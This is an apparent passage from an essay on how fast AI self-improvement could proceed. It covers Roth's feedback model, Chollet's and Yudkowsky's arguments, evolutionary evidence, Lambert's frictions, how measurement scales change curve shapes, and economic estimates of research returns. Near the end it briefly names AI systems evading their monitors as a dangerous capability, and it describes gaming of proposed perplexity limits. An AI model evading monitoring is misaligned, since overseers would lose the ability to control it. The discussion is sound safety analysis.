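But the model doesn't specify how long a step lasts. Research starts at 1 and initially grows by 1 per unit of time, so one unit is the time the first system would need, at its starting speed, to repeat all the research that went into it. Suppose that this research would take today's AI researchers twenty years to repeat. In the quadratic case, intelligence reaches a hundred times its starting value after 27 units. If the first system works only as fast as today's researchers, that is 540 years. If it works a hundred times as fast, it is about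 five and a half years, and if it works a thousand times as fast, about six and a half months. All three are the same quadratic curve, just as growth of 1% a year and doubling every day are both exponential, in a comparison that Roth makes himself. (The meaning of a score such as 17 or 100 is a further problem, since the scale of intelligence is arbitrary.)

### Replies to the model

In a postscript, Roth credits Hadi Elzayn with pointing out that f(x) = x^(1+ε), with ε > 0, leads to a singularity. Exponential growth is therefore a narrow boundary between polynomial and singular growth. One commenter agreed, but wrote that few people concerned about AI safety expect exactly exponential growth, and that it is more common to expect something faster until natural resources run short. The same commenter thought that the history of technology looks much more like a hyperbola than an exponential.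 Anyone who predicts that economic growth will stay at 3% a year is assuming a constant rate, and that assumption would have failed when growth was 0.3% or 0.03%.

The knife-edge argument is a good reason not to expect exactly exponential growth, but it doesn't show whether growth would be faster or slower than that. The historical argument supports faster growth, though the failed population forecast is a warning against extending such curves.

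Another objection came from a commenter who found it more natural, and more common in practice, for each clever trick to raise efficiency by 10% than to add a fixed unit. If every unit of research multiplies intelligence by 1.1, the growth rate of intelligence in Roth's model is proportional to its square, and intelligence reaches infinity after about 10.5 units of time. Roth conceded that multiplicative gains make exponential growth more plausible, and said he had not thought of this simple point. His model can still accommodate such gains. If each one requires total accumulated research to increase by 10%, growth is exponential, and if it requires a 15% increase, growth is quadratic. As the commenter said, which of these is right is an empirical question.

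Roth's model also holds hardware fixed. A commenter argued that in standard economic growth models, output depends on both machines and technology, and an AI could spend its output on either. Even if technology doesn't change, machines that build more machines grow exponentially. If technology also improves, even with severely diminishing returns, the percentage growth rate keeps rising and the equations lead to a singularity. The commenter accepted that building machines, and eventually extracting the materials for them, could stretch the process from weeks to years.

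One commenter developed a suggestion from another, called Paul, that progress in hardware and progress in algorithms multiply each other. If each contributes a factor of R^(2/3), either alone would produce quadratic growth in intelligence, but together they would make research accumulate at the rate R^(4/3) and reach infinity at time 3. So evidence of diminishing returns in algorithms alone, or in chips alone, doesn't show that the whole process has them.

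Another reply leaves out f and relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer architecture which says that speeding up one part of a job helps only until the remaining part limits the speed of the whole. Suppose AIs work a thousand times as fast as people. If they can do 90% of AI research and people must do the rest, research goes about 10 times as fast as before. At 99% it goes about 91 times as fast, and at 100% a thousand times. The commenter expected such a jump when the last indispensable human task disappears, whether or not returns diminish. Growth might be quadratic both before and after the jump, but it would be much faster afterwards. The commenter also noted the opposing view that the human share may shrink ever more slowly, as in the saying that the last 10% takes 90% of the work, and was undecided about fast takeoff.

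Finally, intelligence may be the wrong quantity to plot. In Roth's equations, intelligence (I) is the speed of research, and R is everything the research has found out. One commenter suggested that R is closer to capability, since a system that knows a lot of concrete things can do a lot. When f is the square root, intelligence grows linearly, which Roth calls "hardly an explosion", but accumulated research grows quadratically. By time 1,000, the system is 501 times as intelligent as at the start and has about 251,000 times as much research. Plotting R instead of I doesn't change which choices of f give polynomial growth and which give exponential growth, but people could find the growth in research alarming even if the growth in intelligence looked modest.

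A commenter named Jacob thought AI safety research was urgent even without an intelligence explosion. He guessed that making AI safe would take ten to thirty years of research, and he considered that reason enough to start, even with a median estimate at the time that advanced AI was fifty years away.

### Chollet's bottlenecks

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, made a broader case for slow growth in his essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* (2017). He argues that a brain is only one part of a system that includes a body, tools, other people and a culture, so improving the brain soon makes some other part the bottleneck, just as a faster conveyor belt doesn't speed up a whole factory. In an AI Podcast interview clip, *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, he accepts that recursive self-improvement is "absolutely a real thing" but says it typically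 doesn't lead to an explosion, because no system exists in isolation.

Chollet points out that self-improving systems are already common. Better manufacturing robots can be used to make even better ones, larger empires can conquer more, and richer investors have more to invest. He considers science the closest existing thing to a self-improving AI, and says its progress is linear. He thinks physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as in the previous half-century, even though physicists had better tools. He attributes this partly to the growth of knowledge, which makes researchers train longer and specialize more narrowly. He expects civilization to keep improving its own intelligence "at a roughly linear pace", with AI as one more tool.

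Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) answered Chollet's essay passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Chollet had written that no complex real-world system can follow the rule X(t + 1) = X(t) × a, with a above 1, which is compound growth. Yudkowsky replied that world GDP is a clear counterexample. The economy has always met bottlenecks, and people have found ways around them, which is why it did not run out of wheat in the year 1200.

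The GDP example refutes the general rule. Chollet's own example of personal investing is also an odd choice, since compound interest is a standard example of exponential growth. But the GDP example is much weaker evidence for a fast explosion, because a self-improving AI could improve at the rate the economy grows and still take centuries to improve a thousandfold.

Yudkowsky's better example of speed is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. In three days, without studying any human games, it far surpassed the knowledge people had built up over many generations. He treats this as evidence that one system can quickly surpass what a civilization has accumulated, not as a case of recursive self-improvement. Go is a favourable case, though, because the rules are fixed, the computer can tell who won, and another game takes only computing time. The bottlenecks that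 Chollet worries about were therefore mostly absent. Some tasks in AI research share these features, but many don't.

Yudkowsky tests several of Chollet's points by asking whether they would also have shown that humans can't be much smarter than chimpanzees. Chimpanzees also depend on their environment, and better brain parts would have been hard to coordinate for them too. This test works against any claim that intelligence must level off near the human level, but it isn't evidence against linear growth, because the rise in intelligence from apelike ancestors to humans took millions of years and could have been linear throughout.

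Chollet and Yudkowsky agree about limits more than their tone suggests. Chollet says that self-improving systems tend to show linear progress or S-shaped progress, which eventually levels off. Yudkowsky accepts that physical law must eventually stop any growth. He calls inferring safety from this the "bounded, therefore harmless" fallacy, and compares it to trusting a fireproof suit in a supernova because a supernova isn't infinitely hot. Chollet would need to show that the curve levels off at a low level, which general remarks about bottlenecks can't establish.

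Bottlenecks also reduce a speed-up without necessarily cancelling it. Yudkowsky imagines AI researchers who think a thousand times faster and can use computers but can't run new physical experiments. He guesses that waiting for computers might cut the gain in progress from a thousandfold to fiftyfold. The number is only an illustration, but such a speed-up would also apply to linear progress. A field that advances by the same amount every year would make fifty years of progress in one.

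Yudkowsky's answer on science is less convincing. He broadly agrees that recent scientific progress looks linear, and he mostly blames human bureaucracy, which he would not expect to hamper a single unified AI. He adds, correctly, that people must learn everything from scratch while software can copy what it knows. But he offers little evidence in the MIRI reply that bureaucracy is to blame, and if ideas are simply getting harder to find, an AI would face the same difficulty.

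### What evolution suggests about diminishing returns

Yudkowsky had set out a fuller case in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He compares self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, whose course depends on how many new neutrons each neutron produces on average. If the number is below one, the reaction dies out, and he calls the AI equivalent an intelligence "fizzle". He pictures AI gradually speeding up the world economy if the number is slightly above one, and an explosion if it is well above one. He stresses that he isn't arguing by analogy, since uranium atoms are not intelligent.

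The comparison still shows that two processes can both grow exponentially but at very different speeds. In the first reactor, at Chicago in 1942, each neutron produced 1.0006 new ones on average, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because about 0.6% of the neutrons come out late, from the breakdown of fission products. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough on their own to produce 1.0006 new ones per neutron, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. Both reactions have the same multiplication factor, but the second would be 1,200 times as fast because the time between generations is shorter.

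Yudkowsky uses hominid evolution to estimate the returns on improving minds. This evidence can test Roth's assumption because natural selection doesn't become more effective as brains improve. A graph of intelligence against accumulated selection would therefore be something like Roth's function f, without the feedback.

Brain size is one piece of evidence. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation allows the same thinking with slightly less energy. If extra thinking were worth little, or extra neurons added little thinking, selection would favour a smaller brain that did the same work. Hominid brains grew instead, and human brains are now about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, so better brain design must have made additional brain tissue more worthwhile. Economists call the same effect the Jevons paradox. For example, more efficient lighting can lead people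 to spend more on light. Yudkowsky also notes that a fourfold increase is modest, so large gains in intelligence did not require a hundredfold increase in hardware.

The timing of human evolution is the other evidence against steeply diminishing returns. Evolution took about 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, and 1.8 million to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans. If each step up in intelligence needed ten times as much selection as the one before, the second interval should have been far longer. Yudkowsky reads the record of brain sizes and tools as linear or slightly faster than linear. He adds that if returns diminished steeply, other species should have nearly caught up with humans, as with poison, where millions of species are poisonous and none dominates.

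A critic could answer that selection for intelligence grew more intense over time, perhaps a thousandfold, which concealed the rising difficulty. Yudkowsky replies that, according to population genetics, a mutation that raises fitness by a fraction s has a probability of about 2s of spreading through the whole population, and takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations to spread, where N is the population size. In a population of 10,000, a mutation with a 1% advantage has a 2% chance of spreading and needs about 1,800 generations. One with a 0.01% advantage has a 0.02% chance and needs about 184,000 generations, which is comparable to the few hundred thousand separating humans from chimpanzees. So if the benefit of each mutation had shrunk very far, evolution would nearly have stopped.

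He admits that sexual selection might have rewarded tiny differences in intelligence out of proportion to their usefulness, in which case the real returns could have fallen while the fitness returns did not. He also admits that evolving a better mind almost certainly differs in difficulty from engineering one, and that all the most impressive data come from a single species.

A more basic problem with using this evidence against Roth is that it can't distinguish mild diminishing returns, which give quadratic growth, from no diminishing returns, which give exponential growth. If returns to selection followed x^(2/3), the rule that gives quadratic growth, with selection counted from *Australopithecus*, progress per million years would have been about 38% slower in the second interval than in the first. Nobody can score extinct hominids finely enough to detect that, particularly if selection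 was also intensifying. Evolution is still decent evidence against very steep diminishing returns, the kind that would make self-improvement fizzle out.

### Lossy self-improvement

In *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, applies the friction argument to an industry that already uses AI to build AI. He writes that a runaway loop would require models to keep improving their successors, each round to bring bigger improvements than the last, and the loop to run without losing efficiency. He agrees that models are becoming central to AI development but expects friction to keep these conditions from holding. He predicts that in hindsight the trend will look "more linear than exponential".

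Lambert's first friction is that AI can automate only a narrow part of research. Agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's error on a test set, but a better score doesn't always make a model more useful to people. Lambert says over 90% of the challenge in the later stages of training is getting the last 1–3% of performance, especially without making the model worse at other things. He remembers similar excitement during his doctorate about software that would search automatically for better model designs, but that software never changed his job.

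Lambert's second argument is that extra agents help less and less. One researcher can get a lot out of three or four agents, and some can make use of thirty or forty, but few people could think up three or four hundred useful tasks a day. Agents built on the same model also tend to propose similar solutions. Lambert invokes Amdahl's law, under which the parts of a process that don't speed up limit the overall gain. Here those parts are the intuition of the best few researchers and the time needed to run experiments. Yudkowsky gives an example of the same effect among people, a chess match that Garry Kasparov won against thousands of players coordinating online. Yudkowsky blames the slowness of human speech, which software might avoid. But the match also suggests that one better mind can be worth thousands of slightly weaker ones, and more agents of the same quality would not supply a better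 mind.

The third friction is competition inside companies for money and computing power, which people allocate among projects. In the original essay, Lambert calls this a very minor drag on the rate of improvement. By September, in *Where I stand on RSI* (Lambert, 2026), he calls resource bottlenecks and politics a major factor.

Lambert knows how companies build models, and the frictions he describes are more specific than Chollet's, but they don't imply linear growth in particular. Amdahl's law limits how many times faster research can go while people still do part of it. If capability was rising by a fixed amount each year before AI began to help, a tenfold limit gives a line ten times as steep. If it was already compounding, the same limit gives an exponential that compounds ten times as fast. The limit would also rise if later models acquired some of the judgement that people now supply.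 Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* treats a shortage of data as a friction that would slow the process without stopping it. It predicts that AI will get better at AI research very rapidly, and perhaps much more slowly at less related parts of the economy, where it has to learn from specialized data.

Some early evidence suggests that friction has not cancelled out all the gains. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores rose as much in the past year as they would previously have risen in two. METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI help with coding, though with substantial uncertainty, and Anthropic redacted the most useful evidence. A single doubling of pace is equally consistent with the start of an explosion and with faster linear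 growth. Jean-Stanislas Denain, of the research group Epoch AI, told Lambert in *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness* (2026) that the figures AI companies have published are not very strong evidence of imminent self-sustaining acceleration, though he thinks the feedback loop is important enough to track.

Although Lambert argues for slower growth, his original essay predicts "momentous, socially destabilizing changes" within a few years. In September he said his view was close to that of Richard Ngo, who expects no superintelligence within eight years but progress fast enough that the people who predicted it will seem to have been right. Lambert says he is very uncertain, and that foundational breakthroughs of the kind that take imagination would change his mind.

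Lambert was surprised by the dates that three AI researchers gave in a podcast, because he agreed with most of what they said about the limits of current methods. John Schulman expected AI to make AI researchers ten times as productive in about two years, which Beren Millidge found plausible. Charlie O'Neill thought it would take five to ten years, because researchers would still have to absorb information and decide which experiment to run next. This reasoning is very close to Lambert's argument about human intuition. Yet O'Neill gave the same five to ten years for AI that surpasses the top human experts at all computer-based work.

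## How the choice of measure changes the shape of growth

Every growth curve so far has plotted a number for capability, but there is no established way to assign that number. Suppose one measure of capability doubles every year, from 1 to 2, 4, 8 and 16. A second measure that counts the doublings would go from 0 to 1, 2, 3 and 4. The first grows exponentially and the second linearly, even though both describe the same systems on the same dates. In general, if A grows exponentially, log A grows linearly.

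Quadratic growth changes shape just as easily. If capability grows as 1, 4, 9, 16, its square root grows linearly and its square grows with the fourth power of time. The feedback exponent p is 1/2 for capability, 0 for its square root and 3/4 for its square. If 1, 4, 9 and 16 are base-10 logarithms, the underlying quantity grows from 10 to ten thousand, a billion and ten quadrillion, which is super-exponential. A prediction that AI will improve "only quadratically" is therefore meaningless unless it specifies the measure.

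Ord, in Forethought's paper on intelligence explosions, points out that people disagree about what intelligence is, and that even if they agreed on how to rank every AI system, they would still have no obvious way to put numbers on the ranking. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that all current measures of AI have the second problem. One degree Celsius is always the same difference in temperature, but no AI score has a unit that always stands for the same amount of improvement. Somebody who gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test is probably better at maths than somebody who gets 4, but not 50% better.

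### Scoring a chess program

The problem appears even in chess, where the measurements are unusually good. A lead of 400 Elo points predicts that a player is a 10-to-1 favourite, counting a draw as half a win. Elo is a logarithmic measure of a more basic quantity, playing strength, and the odds between two players equal the ratio of their strengths. A player with a 400-point lead is therefore ten times as strong, and one with a 100-point lead is 10^(100/400), or about 1.78, times as strong.

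Suppose a program starts 400 points below the human champion, whose rating never changes, and gains 100 points a year.

| Year | Elo relative to champion | Strength (start = 1) | Expected score against champion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −400 | 1 | 9% |
| 2 | −200 | 3.2 | 24% |
| 4 | 0 | 10 | 50% |
| 6 | +200 | 32 | 76% |
| 8 | +400 | 100 | 91% |
| 12 | +800 | 1,000 | 99% |

The program improves linearly in Elo and exponentially in strength. Its expected score follows an S-curve, with growth speeding up until year 4 and slowing down afterwards.

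Ord thinks it is unclear whether progress in computer chess is better described as "linear" or "exponential". Lewis points out that strength has the advantage of a true zero (a player who always loses), so it makes sense to say that one player has twice the strength of another. But Lewis doubts that winning odds fully measure skill at chess. The best engines never lose to people, mostly because they never make a clear mistake, and it would be odd to call them infinitely better for that reason.

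### Exponential computing, linear gains

*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) covers chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration. In each field, a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a roughly fixed improvement in performance, so performance improved linearly as computing power grew exponentially.

According to the Global Priorities Institute's summary of his paper, Thorstad uses this finding as evidence that intelligence grows much more slowly than hardware. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose about 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but he thinks computers did not become 33 million times more intelligent.

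The linear result for chess depends on using Elo. Thompson and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in computing power came with a gain of 242 Elo points, or a fourfold increase in strength. At that rate, 33 million times as much computing power corresponds to a gain of about 1,800 Elo points, or a 35,000-fold increase in strength. Thorstad is right that returns diminish, since 35,000 is far less than 33 million. But strength that rises 35,000-fold in fifty years is growing exponentially, at about 23% a year.

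After the same conversion, strength in chess follows a power law in computing power, with an exponent of about 0.6, and strength in Go also follows a power law. Economists usually assume this kind of relationship, in which multiplying an input by some factor always multiplies the output by a fixed factor. Thompson and colleagues present linear gains from exponential computing as a departure from that assumption, but the conversion removes the contrast.

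The other three fields have no such obvious alternative scale. Ten times as much computing cut the error in three-day temperature forecasts by a third of a degree Fahrenheit. It raised a protein score that runs from 0 to 100 by 6.7 points, though that estimate comes from only five systems. It also raised BP's success rate in drilling exploratory offshore wells by 43 percentage points. The protein score and the success rate can't go above 100, and the forecast error can't go below zero, so none of these measures could show exponential improvement for long, however good the systems became.

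Thompson and colleagues' finding about cost doesn't depend on how anyone scores chess. Going from a rating of 2,000 to 2,242 takes about ten times as much computing power, and reaching 2,484 takes ten times as much again. If computing stops getting cheaper, each step costs ten times as much as the one before, which is a good reason to expect slower progress from hardware.

The scale also matters inside a feedback model, because the capability number sets the speed of research. In Roth's model, if intelligence rises with the logarithm of accumulated research, as Elo does with computing, it reaches only about 9 by time 1,000. If it rises with the 0.6 power, as playing strength does, it reaches about 8,000. These are different predictions about the world, and we can't use chess ratings to tell which is right. The model needs a measure of capability that is proportional to research speed.

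Economists avoid this problem by modelling computing efficiency, and therefore the supply of AI labour. Ord says they are really modelling a "labour explosion". He regards the result as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent.

### What relabelling leaves unchanged

If a new scale ranks systems in the same order, it doesn't change the date when systems reach each level. The chess program matches the champion in year 4 in every column of the table.

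Changing the measure also doesn't affect whether growth is singular, provided that the two measures grow without bound together. Ord calls such measures "similar", and A and log A are an example. If A passes every finite level before some date, log A does too. With p = 2 and k = 1, A reaches 10 at time 0.9, 100 at time 0.99 and 1,000 at time 0.999, while its natural logarithm reaches only 2.3, 4.6 and 6.9. Both become infinite at time 1, but the logarithm shows little sign of this until very late.

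Whether growth is exponential or super-exponential can depend on how it is measured. If a program's total Elo gain rises with the square of time, to 100 points after one year, 400 after two and 900 after three, its odds of beating a fixed opponent are multiplied by about 1.8 in the first year, 5.6 in the second and 18 in the third. The same growth is quadratic in Elo points and super-exponential in the odds of winning. So a definition of an intelligence explosion that requires a rising percentage growth rate is incomplete unless it specifies a measure.

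### Infinite on one scale, 100% on another

One measure of an ability can grow without bound while another measure of the same ability stays bounded. Suppose a system gets 90% of its tasks right and improves by one percentage point a month. At the start it fails once in 10 tasks. After five months it fails once in 20, after nine months once in 100, and after ten months it never fails. The average number of tasks between failures grows hyperbolically, going to infinity at ten months, while reliability rises linearly to 100%.

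Ord draws the same contrast using time between failures instead of tasks, to show that a capability measure could reach infinity without breaking any physical law. He borrows a term from physics and calls this a coordinate singularity, because it comes from the choice of measure. The first mathematical description of a black hole, in 1916, contained a singularity at the event horizon, and physicists took decades to establish that it came from their choice of coordinates.

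METR's time horizon, one of the most widely used measures of AI progress, resembles time between failures. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time. If a model had a constant 1% chance of going wrong for each minute a task takes a person, its horizon would be about 69 minutes. Halving that chance would double the horizon, and removing it would make the horizon infinite.

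Ord grants that time horizons have grown exponentially, or perhaps faster, but he says an infinite horizon would show only that a model could do this kind of task with perfect reliability at any length. The model might still learn slowly from new experience or lack creativity, and another system might solve much harder problems with less computing power. He also thinks a horizon heading for infinity is unlikely to make each round of self-improvement much shorter, because the horizon measures duration, not speed.

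Lewis argues that the horizon is roughly exponential in a model's total score on METR's tasks, so steady gains in score appear as exponential growth in the horizon. He calculates that if the horizon were proportional to capability, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be bigger than all the progress before Opus 4.5. Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, gives a nearly straight line over the same years. Lewis thinks the two graphs show essentially the same progress, with the vertical axis transformed.

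The measures can also give different estimates of how much progress has sped up. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts the acceleration at 90% in its index, starting in April 2024, and at 40% in time horizons, starting that October. The fact that both measures show some acceleration matters more than either figure, though Lewis warns that both results could partly reflect how people design benchmarks.

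In practice, METR is running out of tasks long enough to test the newest models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR found the model Claude Mythos Preview could work for "at least" 16 hours, about the most METR could measure without new tasks.

### The dispute over perplexity

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure that doesn't need tasks. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Its perplexity is low if it gave high probabilities to the tokens that came next. A perplexity of 4 means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, which they call the loss.

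Pachocki wants developers to agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a specific milestone. A week later, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman were also calling for agreed limits, with safeguards required before each step up.

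OpenAI's own figures show that the size of a change in log-perplexity is a poor guide to the change in ability. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives the log-perplexity as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability given to the correct token rose from about 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the last model. Nobody would have guessed from those percentages that the model would produce groundbreaking mathematics. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a similar remark by Yudkowsky, that no one had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the axis.

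The scale also has an unknown floor, because some text is impossible to predict. If the floor were zero, the fall from 0.99 to 0.76 would have covered 23% of the possible distance. If it were 0.6, the same fall would have covered 59%. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026. Ord worries that the shape of the graph is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but doesn't rule it out.

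In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's December reply, Jared Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The most basic is that loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training. For example, Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

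A model with lower perplexity isn't always more capable. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report on Kaplan's post, lists GPT-4.5 with a lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but also a lower capability score (137 against 149). Elo and playing strength always rank two players in the same order, but loss and the capability index rank these two models in opposite orders. They therefore measure different things, and no relabelling can turn one into the other.

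Kaplan also objects that a company can shift the number by changing its training or the format of the test, and that a cap would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example of gaming the measure in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that never produced the letter Z could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite on any text containing a Z, so it would look very weak by this measure.

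Even honest companies could get results that can't be compared. LessWrong user Davidmanheim points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026) that Anthropic's models split words into more tokens than OpenAI's do, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose a model gives the correct word a probability of one quarter. If the word is one token, the perplexity is 4. If it is two tokens with a probability of one half each, the perplexity is 2, although the model predicts the word equally well.

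Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal. They expect auditors to notice blatant gaming and think a shared test set would solve most of the problems with comparing companies. They accept that today's base models may already be good enough to be trained further into a superhuman AI researcher under the cap. They see this as a reason to add other limits, and they prefer an incomplete limit to none. That seems right as long as nobody treats staying under the limit as proof of safety.

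### Dates of dangerous abilities

An AI system becomes dangerous when it can do particular things, such as break into well-defended computer networks or evade the people monitoring it. The choice of measure can make its progress look linear, quadratic or exponential, but it doesn't change the date when the system can first do each of these things.

Forecasts of that date do depend on the scale, because forecasters usually extend whichever line looks straight. Someone who saw only the chess program's first two years and extended a straight line in Elo would correctly predict that the program would catch the champion in year 4. A straight line in expected score would put the date in the middle of year 5, and one in strength would put it in year 8. So a forecaster needs a reason, beyond convenience, to expect a trend to stay straight on the chosen scale.

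A numerical limit also works only if someone knows which abilities appear at that number. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, but says he doesn't know what they will be. According to oaoage, Anthropic's alternative is to track general capability along with models' ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The last two measures are closer to the abilities that matter, but they still need thresholds.

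Those thresholds may be at unexpected places on the scale. Lewis observes that an autopilot may be useless until it is almost perfectly reliable, whereas a system that makes scientific breakthroughs could be transformative at any success rate above zero. Some attacks are like the breakthroughs, in that a low success rate can be enough. A system that breaks into a network in one attempt out of a hundred will show up as 1% on a chart of average success, but with 300 independent attempts it has a 95% chance of getting in.

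## What the evidence says about returns to AI research

Economic models of self-improvement track computing efficiency instead of intelligence. Growth in efficiency speeds up only if the extra AI labour outweighs the rising difficulty of finding ideas. Several groups have tried to measure this balance, and since November 2026 some direct evidence has also come from inside an AI company.

### The standard model

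Tadepalli starts from an equation that growth economists have used for human research since the 1990s:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

A is efficiency, L is the research labour devoted to improving it, and δ (delta) sets the pace. The exponent λ (lambda) determines how much progress speeds up when more people work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. In practice some researchers duplicate each other's work, so λ is probably lower. If λ is 0.5, doubling the speed takes four times as many researchers.

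The other parameter, β, describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a team of fixed size improves efficiency by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, the team improves efficiency by a fixed amount every year, so its percentage gains halve whenever efficiency doubles.

Now suppose that AI does all the research. The amount of AI labour is computing power, C, times efficiency, so L = CA. Putting this into the equation gives

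dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

With computing power fixed, δC^λ is a constant, so this is the general growth equation with p = 1 + λ − β. Dividing both sides by A shows that the percentage growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). Economists call the ratio r = λ/β the returns to research. As AI improves, the percentage growth rate rises if r is above 1 and falls if r is below 1.

If λ = 0.5 and β = 1, then r = 0.5. When efficiency doubles, the AI workforce doubles too, and research goes about 1.41 times as fast. But each percentage gain now takes twice as much work, so the percentage growth rate falls to 71% of what it was, and the next doubling takes 1.41 times as long. The feedback exponent is 1 + 0.5 − 1 = 1/2, so growth is exactly quadratic.

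A ratio of 0.5 can also produce growth that isn't quadratic. With λ = 1 and β = 2, for example, p is 0 and growth is linear. With λ = 0.25 and β = 0.5, efficiency rises with the fourth power of time. We can use an estimate of r to tell whether growth would be faster or slower than exponential, but not which power of time it would follow.

The model also does not account for how clever any one system is. A hundredfold gain in efficiency could mean a hundred times as many copies of the same mediocre researcher. Tadepalli points out that, under this model, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and builds a different model partly to avoid it.

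### Estimates from past research

We can estimate r without measuring λ and β separately. While people did the research, both research labour and efficiency grew at fairly steady percentage rates. Efficiency can grow steadily only if the extra researchers exactly make up for the rising difficulty, which means that λ times the growth rate of research labour equals β times the growth rate of efficiency. So r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research labour, or the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research labour.

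In Tadepalli's central figures, efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and staff at leading AI companies about 2.4-fold, which gives an r of 1.07, only just above 1.

Earlier estimates used the same idea in other fields. In 2024, Erdil and colleagues estimated 0.83 for computer chess. In a March 2025 Forethought paper, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson compared the rate of software progress in several areas of machine learning and computer science with growth in the number of human researchers. They concluded that software was probably improving faster than research effort was growing. Later in 2025, Davidson and Houlden published an estimate for computer vision, and Ho and Whitfill published estimates for vision and language models.

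The table uses Tadepalli's compilation of these results. Its last column is only an illustration of how long efficiency would take to rise a thousandfold if λ is 0.5, computing power is fixed and efficiency initially grows at a rate of one doubling a year.

| Estimate | Field | r | Range | Years to a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic example | – | 0.5 | – | 88 |
| Erdil and colleagues | computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 14.5 |
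| Tadepalli | mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 8.9 |
| Davidson and Houlden | computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 7.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 7.1 |
| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 4.9 |
| Eth and Davidson | several software fields | – | 1–4 | 3.6–10 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but four of the six ranges extend well below it. I don't think these estimates establish acceleration or rule it out.

 

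Crossing 1 also affects the eventual shape of growth more than the dates. Going from 0.83 to 1.07 turns sub-exponential growth into singular growth, but in this example only shortens the wait from 14.5 years to 8.9. The starting pace could easily matter more. Eth and Davidson expect that soon after AI can automate research, companies will be able to run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. With λ at 0.5, a workforce 100 times as large would make research start out 10 times as fast, and every figure in the last column would fall to a tenth. The quadratic example would then take about nine years.

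All these estimates credit past gains to researchers, but those researchers also had more computing power for experiments every year. If some of the gains came from the extra experiments, an AI workforce on fixed hardware would make less progress than these estimates imply.

### Computing power as a bottleneck

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) address this problem by replacing labour in the standard equation with research effort, which combines labour and computing power. The result depends on how well labour and computing power can substitute for each other.

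If good researchers can manage with fewer experiments by choosing and designing them better, growth accelerates when λ exceeds β, as before. If every idea eventually needs a test that uses a lot of compute, the available hardware limits research effort, however many AI researchers there are. Growth can then keep accelerating only if β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find. Whitfill and Wu consider a negative β fairly implausible, because human researchers alone would then be enough to cause an explosion. In an intermediate case, the comparison with β uses λ multiplied by labour's share of research effort. If that share is a half, an r of 1.2 falls to 0.6.

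Under a hard ceiling, extra researchers no longer help, so λ drops out and p becomes 1 − β. In the earlier example, where β is 1, quadratic growth becomes linear. If β is 0.5, growth under the ceiling is quadratic.

To find out which case applies, Whitfill and Wu looked at what AI companies had bought. Between 2014 and 2024, computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. Companies that could easily substitute one for the other should have responded by buying far more computing per employee. Economists measure this response with the elasticity of substitution, where values above 1 mean easy substitution and values below 1 mean a bottleneck. Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of 2.58 from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek.

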